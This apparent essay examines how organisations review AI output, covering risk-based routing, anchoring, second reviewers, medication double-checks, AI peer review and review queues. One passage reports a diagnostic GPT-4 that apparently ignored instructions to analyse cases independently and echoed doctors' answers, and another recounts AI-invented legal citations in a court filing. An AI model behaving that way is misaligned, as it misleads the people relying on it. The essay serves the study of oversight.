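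The rule saved so much work because a small group of examinations contained most of the cancers. In an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% of examinations with the top score contained 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. The 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 contained only six. Radiologists may have missed some cancers in this group, since only one of them read each image and knew that the AI had rated it low risk.

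The trial did not test letting low-risk mammograms through unread, though those six cancers might tempt a hospital to do so. It also can't separate the benefit of the routing from that of the marks on the images. Radiologists at a single centre did all the reading, and most had years of experience in breast imaging. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of women treated for tumours that would never have harmed them. Results from elsewhere are similar, although they don't come from randomised trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, up from 7.0 before, with a third less reading work.

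Improving the score may help pick out cancers that radiologists already recognise without helping with the ones they overlook, which matter most for safety. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the AI used in the Swedish trial with a newer one, using Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed.

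On the figures used here, reading routine insurance claims isn't worth a handler's time, so an insurer would waste time by copying the Swedish rule and having one handler read every draft and a second read the riskiest tenth. Missing a cancer does far more harm than mispaying a claim for a phone screen, so a mammogram is worth checking at a much lower risk of error.

### Telling the reviewer where to look

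A risk score can flag a case that may contain an error, but it doesn't show where the error is. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated what could happen if an AI also pointed to specific discrepancies. SNAP is the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to bear part of the cost if their error rate reaches 6%. This rate is the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits.

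The simulation compared three ways of choosing what experienced staff should check before a payment goes out. With risk scores, reviewers search the cases most likely to contain an error, based on past patterns. With AI flags, they check specific problems, such as a wage on a payslip that differs from the one a caseworker entered. In the combined method, they check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search unflagged cases in order of risk.

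Of the 27 states and other jurisdictions that started at or above the limit, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk scores alone 25 and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores worked, risk scores typically required about seven times as much spending on reviewers. AI flags didn't bring some states below the limit because an AI that reads documents can't detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Massachusetts, for example, was still above the limit when it ran out of errors that the AI could detect.

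No state has yet shown that an AI can do this, and the cost advantage depends partly on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions. He assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and fixes a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. He also assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and that one flag in five is a false alarm. When he varied these figures, the combined method remained cheaper than risk scores in most jurisdictions. The result for AI flags alone varied more. They were cheaper in as few as 14 jurisdictions or as many as all 27, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect.

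In Lijo's terms, a good flag lowers κ, because the reviewer no longer has to search the whole file. But it can narrow her attention. In the simulation, reviewers who had checked a flag did not search the rest of that case, which is one reason the combined method failed in Washington, D.C. A handler given a draft flagged for a doubtful invoice date could resolve the date and still miss that the AI had applied the wrong policy.

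### What a random sample adds

A random sample is a poor way to catch errors, as the fourth row of the insurer's table shows, but every other rule depends on estimates that only a sample of all the work can provide. Chohlas-Wood could run his simulation because each state already draws a random sample of SNAP households every month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and record the cause of each mistake, including undisclosed income that no AI flag would have revealed.

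If the insurer reviews only complex claims, it has no direct way to notice when routine claims get worse. Suppose a new invoice format raises the AI's error rate on routine claims from 0.5% to 3%. The insurer would then send out 24 wrong routine decisions a week, more than the total number of errors before review in the original example, while the results from its review of complex claims stayed the same. If someone also carefully checked 50 random routine claims a week, they would find about six errors in four weeks, compared with one at the old error rate. At 3%, routine claims would be well above the threshold, and each would be worth about six minutes of a handler's time.

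## How can a reviewer stay independent of the AI and of other reviewers?

Once the insurer has decided which claims a handler reviews, it must decide what she sees first. If she opens the AI's draft before the file, she reads the invoice already knowing that the AI proposes a refusal, and she may look for reasons to agree. The first answer people see pulls their own judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A colleague's approval can have the same effect on a second handler.

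### Seeing the AI's answer first or last

The company could show the handler the draft and the file together. It could instead have her record a decision from the file alone, then show her the draft and let her revise. Or the handler and the AI could each decide without seeing the other's decision, with software comparing the two and a senior colleague settling disagreements.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who saw an AI's estimate moved about halfway from their own estimate towards it, on average. That would be reasonable if the AI was about as accurate as they were, but they moved further under time pressure, which doesn't make the AI more accurate. The order in which reviewers see information also matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary swayed people's ratings more when they saw it before users' reviews than after them. The users' reviews had the same influence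 in either position.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test with experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings, and could then revise their diagnosis.

| | AI shown with the X-ray | Own diagnosis first |
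|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's flagged findings that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per X-ray | 191 seconds | 189 seconds |

The two rows that separate right from wrong AI answers cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. On those findings, the radiologists who judged first gained four points where the AI was wrong and lost two where it was right. On these figures, judging first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they illustrate how a reviewer who is less anchored on the AI also ignores more of its good advice.

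After committing to their own judgements, the radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An independent judgement is useful mainly because it exposes disagreements, but here the disagreements had almost no effect.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a similar trade-off among 199 laypeople. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find a substitute for the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing"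 because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

When the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion immediately and 27% for those in the forcing designs. Answering first worked no better than waiting or clicking. But over all the questions, people in the forcing designs scored 57% and those who saw the suggestion immediately scored 56%, so the forcing groups must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse on the AI's errors. An insurer that chose its review screen by asking handlers which they preferred could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

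People sometimes revise a first answer after seeing the AI's. The dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, then corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, they had to judge whether each cited source supported the AI before they could finish. That may have made them reconsider, but their task also differed from the radiologists', and the study had no group that skipped this step.

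### When the AI is the better diagnostician

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders using a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first answered using ordinary reference sources, then received the AI's opinion.

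Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who consulted it second scored 75% beforehand and 82% afterwards. The difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored almost nine points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

The AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors who relied on it usually got good advice. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show which order protects better against a wrong answer. That question matters more to an insurer, because the 980 correct drafts would be correct without a handler's agreement.

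The trial also found anchoring in the other direction, with the AI influenced by the doctors' answers. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the conversation along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it seems not to have done so. Many doctors who thought they were getting a second opinion were getting one based partly on their own. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48%, compared with 3% of matched cases where it had not seen a doctor's answers.

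The remedy is to give the AI only the case and withhold its answer until the doctor has committed to her own. Telling the AI to ignore what is already in the conversation is not enough.

### What an independent judgement costs

Judging the X-ray before seeing the AI's output took the veterinary radiologists no extra time, because they had to examine it anyway. In Everett and colleagues' trial, judging first took doctors 57 seconds longer on cases that lasted about 11 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

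A claims handler would lose more time, because checking a draft against the file is usually quicker than deciding the claim from scratch. Suppose she needs 30 minutes to decide each of the insurer's 200 complex claims alone, but only 11 to check the AI's draft. Deciding every claim alone would then raise the week's work from 37 hours to 100.

Suppose also that she gets 5% of these claims wrong and that her mistakes are independent of the AI's. About 15 of the AI's 16 errors on complex claims then appear as disagreements, along with nine claims that she got wrong and the AI got right. A senior colleague has about 25 claims to settle, and the AI is wrong on most of them, so the colleague has good reason to check each one carefully.

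Whether this is worth 63 extra hours depends on how badly anchoring affects ordinary review. Lijo's model, which ignores anchoring, predicts that with 11 minutes of checking, fewer than two of the 16 errors get through. In that case, separate judgements prevent about one error, which doesn't justify the extra time. If anchoring reduces the handler's catch rate to 60%, more than six errors get through, and separate judgements prevent five or six of them. At ten hours per error, that saves nearly as much time as the method adds. The insurer would do better to reserve the method for claims where an error would lose it far more than ten hours.

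A quicker version is to ask the handler for a few facts before she sees the draft, such as which policy applies and the date of the damage. The software could then show her where the draft differs from her answers. Recording the facts might take two minutes per claim, or less than seven hours for 200 claims. None of the studies above tested this, but it applies her independent judgement to the points where a fluent letter is most likely to mislead her.

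Judging independently might also keep reviewers in practice. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites an observational study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop.

Trattner also reports an experiment on whether the order of evidence and answer affects what people learn. The researchers randomly assigned 552 American adults to three ways of checking ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict immediately. Another saw the evidence and had to make an initial judgement before seeing the AI's verdict. The third practised with sources and no AI. About eight days later, 474 participants returned and judged 16 new claims from evidence alone.

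People who had seen the evidence first did no better on the new claims than those who had seen the verdict first. Their odds of a correct answer were about 21% lower (95% confidence interval: 38% lower to no difference). This doesn't show that the two orders work equally well, and the groups differed in more than the order. The AI's verdicts were always correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether seeing the evidence first helps people catch a wrong one. Organisations should have reviewers judge first to expose disagreements, not to train them, since there is no good evidence yet that it does.

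### What the reviewer should see

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to reduce over-reliance into designs that make people weigh the evidence themselves and designs that give them more information about the AI's reliability. A review screen can do both, but minor details of the display can have large effects.

In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, a red triangle appeared beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was almost the same in both cases and they could see the figure. Radiologists who made their own judgement before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. At the insurer, a draft headed "REFUSE" in red could have a similar effect, even if the next line gives the AI's confidence as 61%.

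Checking an AI's sources helps a reviewer judge whether its answer is right. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating an answer thought at least one source supported it, and 66% of the time when they saw no support. But the physicians judged only about 61% of the individual sources to be supportive, and they were usually persuaded by wrong answers that seemed to have support. The handler therefore needs a link to the customer's record and the whole policy, as well as the extract the AI chose.

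Marking differences also helps reviewers direct their limited time. Everett and colleagues' AI wrote a summary of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with criticism of both. In an earlier trial with the same cases, giving doctors an ordinary version of GPT-4 produced no significant improvement. The summary may explain the better result in Everett's trial, but so may experience with AI, since 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in Everett's. A colleague who checks a handler's corrections should likewise see the original wording beside each change. The drawback is that marks draw attention only to what someone has changed, not to errors that everyone has overlooked.

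Reasons to doubt an AI's answer seem to work better when they come from another source. Buçinca and colleagues told some participants how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and this worked no better than an explanation alone. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did improve, with cues that came partly from other models. For an insurer, a specific reason, such as "The customer holds two policies and the draft cites one", would be more useful than either because the handler would know what to look up.

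### What a second reviewer adds

An insurer worried about missed errors may ask two handlers to approve each draft. Suppose each handler misses a share *m* of the wrong drafts. The correlation *r* between their misses is 0 if one handler's miss doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same drafts.

If the first handler has missed an error, the second misses it with probability *m* + *r*(1 − *m*). Multiplying this by *m* gives the share of errors that gets past both:

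*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The handler who catches 60% of the insurer's 20 weekly errors has an *m* of 0.4. The table shows how many errors go uncaught under different assumptions.

| Reviewers | Share each one misses (*m*) | Correlation (*r*) | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | – | 8 |
| Two | 40% | 0 | 3.2 |
| Two | 40% | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Two | 40% | 1 | 8 |
| Two, both less careful | 60% | 0 | 7.2 |
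| Two, both less careful | 60% | 0.5 | 9.6 |

If the two handlers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second handler misses 70% of the errors her colleague missed, although she misses only 40% of errors overall. If each also relaxes because the other is there and starts to miss 60%, more errors escape than with one careful handler. At this correlation, a rise in each handler's miss rate from 40% to about 52% is enough to cancel the benefit of the second handler.

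Giving one handler more time may catch as many errors as adding a second. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who misses 40% of errors misses 16% if she spends twice as long, the same share as two such reviewers working independently. The model assumes that she would eventually find any error, but real reviewers have blind spots, and a handler who misunderstands a clause won't find the mistake by reading the letter again. A second reviewer helps to the extent that she knows or looks at something different.

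A second reviewer can also spoil correct drafts. If each handler wrongly overrides 1% of the 980 correct drafts and can do so without the other's agreement, together they introduce 19 to 20 new errors. Even if their misses are fully independent, the insurer then ends up with about 23 wrong decisions, compared with 18 after one reviewer and 20 with no review. To benefit from the second reviewer, the insurer has to send both handlers' proposed changes, about 36 drafts a week, to someone who decides which to accept.

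Two handlers who read the same AI summary may do little better than one, as with Skitka's pairs of students who shared a screen. To make them less likely to miss the same errors, the insurer could have one handler compare the draft with the policy while the other recalculates the payment from the invoice, and hide each handler's conclusion from the other until both have finished. Both will still miss errors that can't be detected from the file.

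In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. An extra guard may be the threat, guards may leave the work to one another, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. An insurer could make the last mistake if it let the AI draft harder claims because two people now sign them.

### Nurses' double-checks

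Hospitals have long faced this problem. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes observational data in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, or took cues from the first nurse's behaviour. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

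*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, explains how this can happen. The rules required two nurses to sign for each medicine, and primed checking let them get the second signature quickly. The researchers judged the process to be "performative at best". The wards were short of staff and time, and some nurses thought the check superfluous for a familiar drug. One said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today" about a dose that had not changed for three shifts.

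She reasons much like a handler who has approved 50 correct drafts in a row. The habit persists because she will nearly always be right.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. But the same paper cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent, so hospitals may have learnt much more about the effect of a second signature than about the effect of an independent second check.

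The review of nurses' adherence recommends that the second nurse start from the original order, work out what the patient should receive and only then compare that with the prepared dose. At the insurer, the equivalent would be a second handler who starts from the claim file.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell case

In April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion containing legal authorities that AI had invented. It had filed the motion on 9 April for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. On paper, the firm's safeguards were nearly complete. Its office manual requires lawyers to check all AI output independently before it goes to a court or client (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* adds that lawyers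 must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools, and that the firm tracks completion. In the training, lawyers learn to "trust nothing and verify everything".

The firm told the court that its lawyers had not followed these rules. A separate citation review then missed the invented citations and other errors that seem to have been at least partly human. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the problem. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) reports roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, some to quotations that do not appear in the cases cited.

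It is unclear whether the firm's reviewers looked up each case or assumed that the drafters had done so. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe a similar assumption in academic publishing, where reviewers take a second look at work that the author has supposedly checked. They argue that if the author hasn't checked it, no number of later reviews can replace that first check. At the insurer, a second handler who expects her colleague to have removed most of the errors might receive all 20 errors instead of eight. She would miss eight at her usual rate, and more if she read quickly because she expected few errors.

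The opposing lawyers had not taken part in the drafting and stood to gain from finding a weakness. But earlier in 2026, Law360 reports, Boies Schiller's lawyers failed to catch invented material that a lawyer at another firm had added to their joint filing against Amazon. Two incidents involving different lawyers prove little, but they fit the idea that people check an opponent's work more thoroughly than a colleague's. An organisation can encourage some of this attitude by asking a reviewer for the strongest reason a draft might be wrong, instead of asking whether she approves it.

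A second reviewer also needs time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a brief cited invented authorities even though it carried a local lawyer's name. The lawyer said he had received it at the last minute. He took responsibility for its errors, and the judge fined only the other two lawyers involved.

Above the Law recommends that a junior lawyer print out and check every case, and that a more senior one then do the same. This works only if the senior lawyer opens the cases instead of relying on the junior's ticks. A program that looks up each citation in a database would be a more independent check on whether the case exists, but the lawyers would still have to judge whether it supports the argument.

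### AI as the second reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't tire and costs little, so it seems like an obvious second reader. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them, including different versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

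Pooling different systems clearly helped, but running the same model three times found no additional errors. A second pass by the model that missed an error is therefore a weak safeguard, like asking the handler who misunderstands a clause to read the letter again. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a "fresh" agent review each result from their research agents. A fresh agent hasn't seen the reasoning behind the result, but if it runs on the same model, it may still miss the same errors.

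The systems also missed many of the same errors. Seven of the 100 errors escaped all 11 systems, although the chance of even one doing so would have been less than 2% if the systems' misses had been unrelated. The best system missed 29 errors, and the other ten together found only 22 of those. This may be partly because some errors are hard for any reader to find, but an organisation that estimated the combined miss rate by multiplying the individual rates would still be far too confident.

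All seven errors that went undetected were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement on whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without it, a reader can't rule out that the researchers selected the results that looked best. No system flagged the omission.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and all the systems together made more than 3,600, many of them presumably duplicates. An editor using the pooled comments would have to sort through seven times as many to find 22 more planted errors. Litvak did not measure how many comments were wrong, but each unfounded one could lead the editor to "correct" something that was right. The general-purpose models cost 40 cents or less per paper, so the editor's time would be by far the larger expense.

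Newer models will probably find more than 71. Whether they will also share fewer blind spots is a separate matter.

A person and an AI may make a better pair than two AIs. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, participants' own yes-or-no judgements had a correlation of only 0.23 with the AI's. That figure covers all judgements, while the *r* in the formula concerns only misses. Two reviewers who are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. An insurer can estimate *r* by giving a handler and an AI reviewer the same seeded errors separately and counting how many both miss.

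If the insurer pairs the handler with an AI reviewer, the AI should receive the claim file without the handler's opinion, or it may repeat her view as it did with the doctors. The handler should finish her own reading before she sees the AI's comments. Both may overlook a missing document, so the insurer could also give them a fixed list of what each type of claim file must contain, such as every policy the customer holds.

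## What happens when AI produces more than people can review?

Independent first judgements and second reviewers both use up reviewer time, and an AI can increase its output much faster than a company can hire and train people to check it. Review works as intended only if

outputs × review time per output ≤ reviewer capacity

where the review time is what a proper check takes. Suppose the insurer has two handlers who each review for 35 hours a week, and a proper check takes four minutes. Together they can review at most 1,050 claims a week. Above that number, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, either some outputs go unread or each one gets less attention.

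### Why queues lengthen before the limit

With 1,000 claims a week, the handlers need about 67 of their 70 hours, but a backlog can still form because claims arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer than others. The handlers can't use a quiet hour on Tuesday to review claims that arrive on Thursday, and with only about three spare hours a week, they take a long time to catch up after a busy spell. In standard queueing models, the average wait grows with *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of capacity in use.

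| Claims a week | Share of capacity in use (*u*) | *u*/(1 − *u*) |
|---|---|---|
| 525 | 50% | 1 |
| 840 | 80% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 20 |
| 1,050 or more | 100% or more | The backlog grows without limit |

Going from 840 claims to 1,000 adds 19% to the work and makes the wait five times as long.

The full formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to AI-assisted work, gives the average wait before anyone starts on a task as

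*W* = *u*/(1 − *u*) × (1 + *d*²)/2 × *t*

Here *t* is the average of the times that tasks occupy the team, and *d* is the standard deviation of those times divided by *t*. If every task takes the same time, *d* is zero. The formula assumes that tasks arrive at random and treats the team as one reviewer working at the team's combined speed.

If *d* is 1, a claim at the insurer waits about 8 minutes when there are 840 claims a week and 40 minutes when there are 1,000. No customer would notice either delay. But a wait of 20 times the review time is a serious problem for slower work. If a legal review takes a single specialist two days, each new case would wait about 40 working days.

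The insurer's thin margin is the greater risk. With 840 claims a week, the team has 14 spare hours and can make up for a handler's sick day in half a week. With 1,000 claims, it has just over three spare hours and needs two weeks to catch up.

### When errors come back as work

An error that gets past review can come back as a complaint or a correction, which joins the queue if the same team has to deal with it. Bartolucci and Vivo show that in that case AI can reduce the average time per task and still make tasks wait longer, because a few tasks take far longer than the rest.

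In their example, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average and the time varies little. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that gets past her and later takes more than two hours to put right. The average is 51 minutes, which is still less than an hour. Their formula gives these waits:

| Tasks arriving in ten hours | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
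|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 9 | 5 hours | 3.1 hours |

AI shortens the wait only if the team would otherwise be busy more than about 76% of the time. Below that level, the harm is small in this example. With five tasks in ten hours, a task waits nine minutes longer but takes nine minutes less to handle, so the total time is about the same.

A little returned work can do much more harm when a team is already near the limit of what it can handle. In Lijo's model of checking, a handler who spends four minutes on each draft misses about nine of the week's 20 errors. Suppose four of these come back as complaints, and each takes the same handlers an hour. The average time per claim across the week's 1,000 claims rises only from 4 minutes to 4.24, but the total work rises from 66.7 hours to 70.7. A team that was just keeping up now falls further behind every week.

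AI can also let a team keep up with work it couldn't handle by hand, provided that review and later repairs together take less time than doing the task manually, and that enough of the work goes through the AI. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, if tasks arrived 10% faster than the team could handle them by hand, at least 61% would have to go through the AI to stop the backlog growing.

An organisation can easily misjudge this, because the time spent fixing mistakes may appear in another team's figures. If the insurer sends complaints to a separate department, the claims team will look faster even if the company as a whole is no faster.

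### Why busy reviewers check less

Each minute spent checking one draft delays every draft behind it, so the total delay is greater when the queue is longer. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer weighs this delay against the harm of missing an error. As the queue grows, she needs a stronger suspicion of an error before she checks a draft, and she spends less time on the drafts she does check. Some drafts aren't worth checking even when there is no queue, and more drafts fall into this group as the queue grows.

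The model implies that when work gets harder as well as busier, some drafts that were worth checking no longer are. In one example, the researchers made risky drafts more common and left everything else unchanged. The extra checking and repairs lengthened the queue, and the chance of error at which checking became worthwhile rose from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of being wrong would therefore no longer be checked.

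This is a theory that Bartolucci and Vivo did not test on real reviewers, but some evidence from patent offices is consistent with it. According to research cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, when a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

The reviewer in the model also considers the full cost of a missed error, but a handler judged on how many claims she closes may not.

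### A company that doubled its developers' output

The most detailed field evidence comes from software. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

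By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
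| Share with silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reading everything at the old pace would have taken each reviewer roughly three and a half times as long.

Reviewers do not seem to have put in less effort, even though the percentages fell. If the percentages apply to the same periods as the volumes, then for every 100 pull requests at the start, the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading, and the extra work was approved without comment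 or went through with no human review.

Reviewers may have read carefully before giving some of those approvals without comment. But there were twice as many changes, and they were larger, so it would be surprising if reviewers had read them with the same care and found no more to say.

The waiting times fit the queueing model too. As volume grew in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests began taking more than 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure later fell because the company sent less work through careful review. Among pull requests with written comments, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before volume grew. Part of the reduction in careful review came from a new policy of approving some changes automatically, but the data don't show how much was due to that policy and how much to individual reviewers deciding to check less.

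Despite all this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were about as likely to propose a new feature in the same part of the code as a bug fix. Both findings are evidence against the sudden collapse in quality that many people would have predicted from the fall in human review.

These figures don't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. A team undoes a change only if someone notices a fault, and even then it will often write a fix instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, though He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the faults were old or new. Code that is hard to maintain may cause no visible trouble for years. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people no longer looked for, and the models that wrote the code improved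 over the same period. Because there were three times as many changes, an unchanged share still means about three times as many faulty ones.

This was one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational and found signs of the same pressure. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often.

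### AI-written changes in open-source projects

Open-source code is public, so researchers can see how much recorded review AI-written changes receive. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared merged pull requests from about 2,100 popular projects. No one except the author and bots had reviewed or commented on 79% of the pull requests that a person had written with an AI agent, compared with 20% of those written without AI.

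This means that no second person left a review or comment, though someone may still have read the code. The study doesn't count a developer's own reading of a change she wrote with AI and submitted herself. Among merged changes that agents submitted under their own accounts, fewer than 2% lacked a human review or comment, perhaps because the person who had asked for the change counted as a reviewer. Gao and colleagues also suggest that people may use AI for easier tasks, which need less discussion.

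Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, including unmerged ones. They found no recorded review for 61% of them and only AI reviews for another 23%. But in projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Much of the apparent neglect of AI-written code may therefore come from projects where people rarely leave reviews on anything.

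The two studies report different rates of human review even for code written without AI. Gao and colleagues found human feedback on about 80% of merged changes, whereas Duma and colleagues found it on 31% of all changes. The studies used different samples and definitions of review, and Duma and colleagues couldn't see silent approvals. A figure for "unreviewed AI code" is hard to interpret without such details.

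Duma and colleagues found that about 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A manager who measures oversight by counting comments would include these instructions in the count.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects run by 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the merged changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

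The depth of review changed more. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the amount of code the typical regular contributor submitted almost tripled. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote roughly as many comments as before, spread over much more code. He and colleagues found a similar pattern inside one company.

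### What the insurer could do

The table compares four remedies for the insurer, starting from 1,000 claims a week. The last column assumes that the number of claims grows by 30% a year and the mix stays the same.

| Remedy | Hours needed and available | *u*/(1 − *u*) | Most claims the team can handle | Time until overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 of 70 | 20 | 1,050 | 2 months |
| Add a third handler | 67 of 105 | 1.7 | 1,575 | 1.7 years |
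| Use tools that cut each check to 3 minutes | 50 of 70 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.3 years |
| Review only the 200 complex claims, for 11.2 minutes each | 37 of 70 | 1.1 | 1,875 | 2.4 years |
| Accept only 840 claims a week | 56 of 70 | 4 | 840, by rule | Never, but 160 claims a week must wait or go elsewhere, and more each year |

A third handler helps only if she can do the work holding up the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the people in short supply are often senior reviewers or specialists, who take years to train. Extra sign-offs by senior staff, such as those Amazon reportedly planned, take up more of these people's time. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, about 31% of developers had seen their organisation assign more people or hours to review, but only 11% ranked this among the two most helpful measures.

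Better tools can make each check faster, but it is less clear that an AI reviewer does. Developers in the survey generally thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviews, yet those who used it were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume. This doesn't show that AI made matters worse, because overloaded reviewers may be the ones who turn to it. But the company had already adopted AI review almost everywhere, and its developers still found it harder to keep up.

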